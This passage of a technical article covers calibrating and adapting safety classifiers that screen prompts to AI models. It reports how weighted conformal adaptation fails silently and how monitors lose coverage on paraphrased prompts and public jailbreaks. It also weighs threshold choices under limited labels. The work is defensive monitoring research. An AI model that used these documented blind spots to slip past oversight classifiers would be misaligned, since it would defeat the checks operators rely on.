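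The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so an alarm doesn't mean that the classifier had become less accurate. Variety among harmless prompts can also cause alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and conversations, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative mix brought it down to 2.6%. The simple score test that raised no false alarms for Sandoval and Topcu may therefore do worse on traffic more varied than its reference.

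### When automatic adaptation silently fails

Leong also tested whether a system could adapt after an alarm without new labels. The system used *weighted conformal prediction*, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. It produces a set of plausible labels for each prompt and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The target *coverage*, the share of prompts whose true label is in the set, was 90%.

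The weights come from a second classifier that learns to distinguish old prompts from new ones. An old prompt that looks new gets a high weight. Each prompt's representation consists of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the second classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every calibration case therefore received the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Weighting all cases equally is the same as not weighting them, so the adaptation had almost no effect. Equal weights also put a common diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, at its maximum of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for a good sign.

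This happened for three of the four classifiers under all three kinds of shift that Leong tested. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the adaptation raised it only to 19%. DeBERTa was the exception, with coverage recovering from 39.5% to 78.5%.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights partly solved the problem. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, coverage collapsed again for both. Leong didn't measure how compression affected coverage for the other kinds of shift. Leong also didn't record how often the system abstained, so it may have reached its coverage by sending many more prompts to review.

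### Adjusting a threshold with few labels

Collecting a small stream of new labels removes the need to guess how the traffic has changed. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that receive no feedback on whether their own decisions were right. For each case, the system either makes the decision itself or requests the true label, for example from a human reviewer.

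The method starts with a list of candidate thresholds and requests labels for randomly chosen cases. Each label shows how every candidate would have done on that case. A candidate scores higher if it would have included the true label, and higher still if it would have done so with a tight threshold. For the cases it decides itself, the system picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring those with the best record. Because the labelled cases are chosen at random, the record comes from a fair sample of all traffic, unlike in a cascade that labels only the cases its probe flags as suspicious.

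For a stream of *T* cases, the system requests labels for a fraction 1/*T*^(1/3) of them. Its expected coverage is at least the chosen target minus (2√ln *k* + 1)/*T*^(1/3), where *k* is the number of candidates. This bound holds for any sequence of cases, as long as nobody changes the sequence in response to the system's decisions.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on sorting WildGuardMix prompts into one safe class and 13 types of risk. Their classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, was 79% accurate on those and 59% accurate on adversarial rewrites. With true labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method needed somewhat larger sets of candidate labels to reach the same coverage as a standard method that used every true label.

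The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 32 candidates and the 6,404 adversarial prompts, it allows coverage to fall up to 25 points below the target, and reducing that shortfall to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts. The guarantee also applies to the stream as a whole, so errors could still concentrate in one regime. An operator could run the method separately in each of ten equal regimes, but each run would have a tenth of the cases, which would roughly double the permitted shortfall.

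### The case for a single threshold

A single threshold is simple to explain and maintain, and it can't go wrong because of a mistaken regime label. It is also easier to reset after a model update, because resetting ten regime thresholds requires enough new safe cases in every regime.

A single threshold also makes better use of a small calibration set. Suppose an operator has 590 safe cases, 59 from each of ten regimes, and wants 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%. With so few cases per regime, separate thresholds average an FPR of 1.7%. A single threshold can use the 21st-highest score of all 590, which gives an average FPR of 3.6%. If the scores in all ten regimes are distributed like those of the short requests in the opening example, the single threshold catches about 58% of unsafe cases, compared with about 39% for separate thresholds. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate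 Impact* (2024) also warns that calibrating by group can give highly variable results when there are many groups or few cases in each.

Reserving cases for calibration also leaves fewer for training the monitor. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which models trained on all the data, with ordinary calibration methods, were sometimes better calibrated across groups than models trained with some data set aside for multicalibration.

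These arguments are strongest when regimes have similar scores. In the opening example, where the regimes' safe scores differ by one standard deviation, using a single threshold lowers overall recall by 8 points and recall on short requests by 27 points. An operator can therefore start with one threshold and measure the FPR and recall it produces in each regime. A regime warrants its own threshold if its error rates clearly differ from the rest, the system can recognise it reliably, and there are enough safe cases to calibrate it. If the signal reverses in a regime, the operator has to change the signal there or send that regime's cases to another check, however few labelled cases are available.
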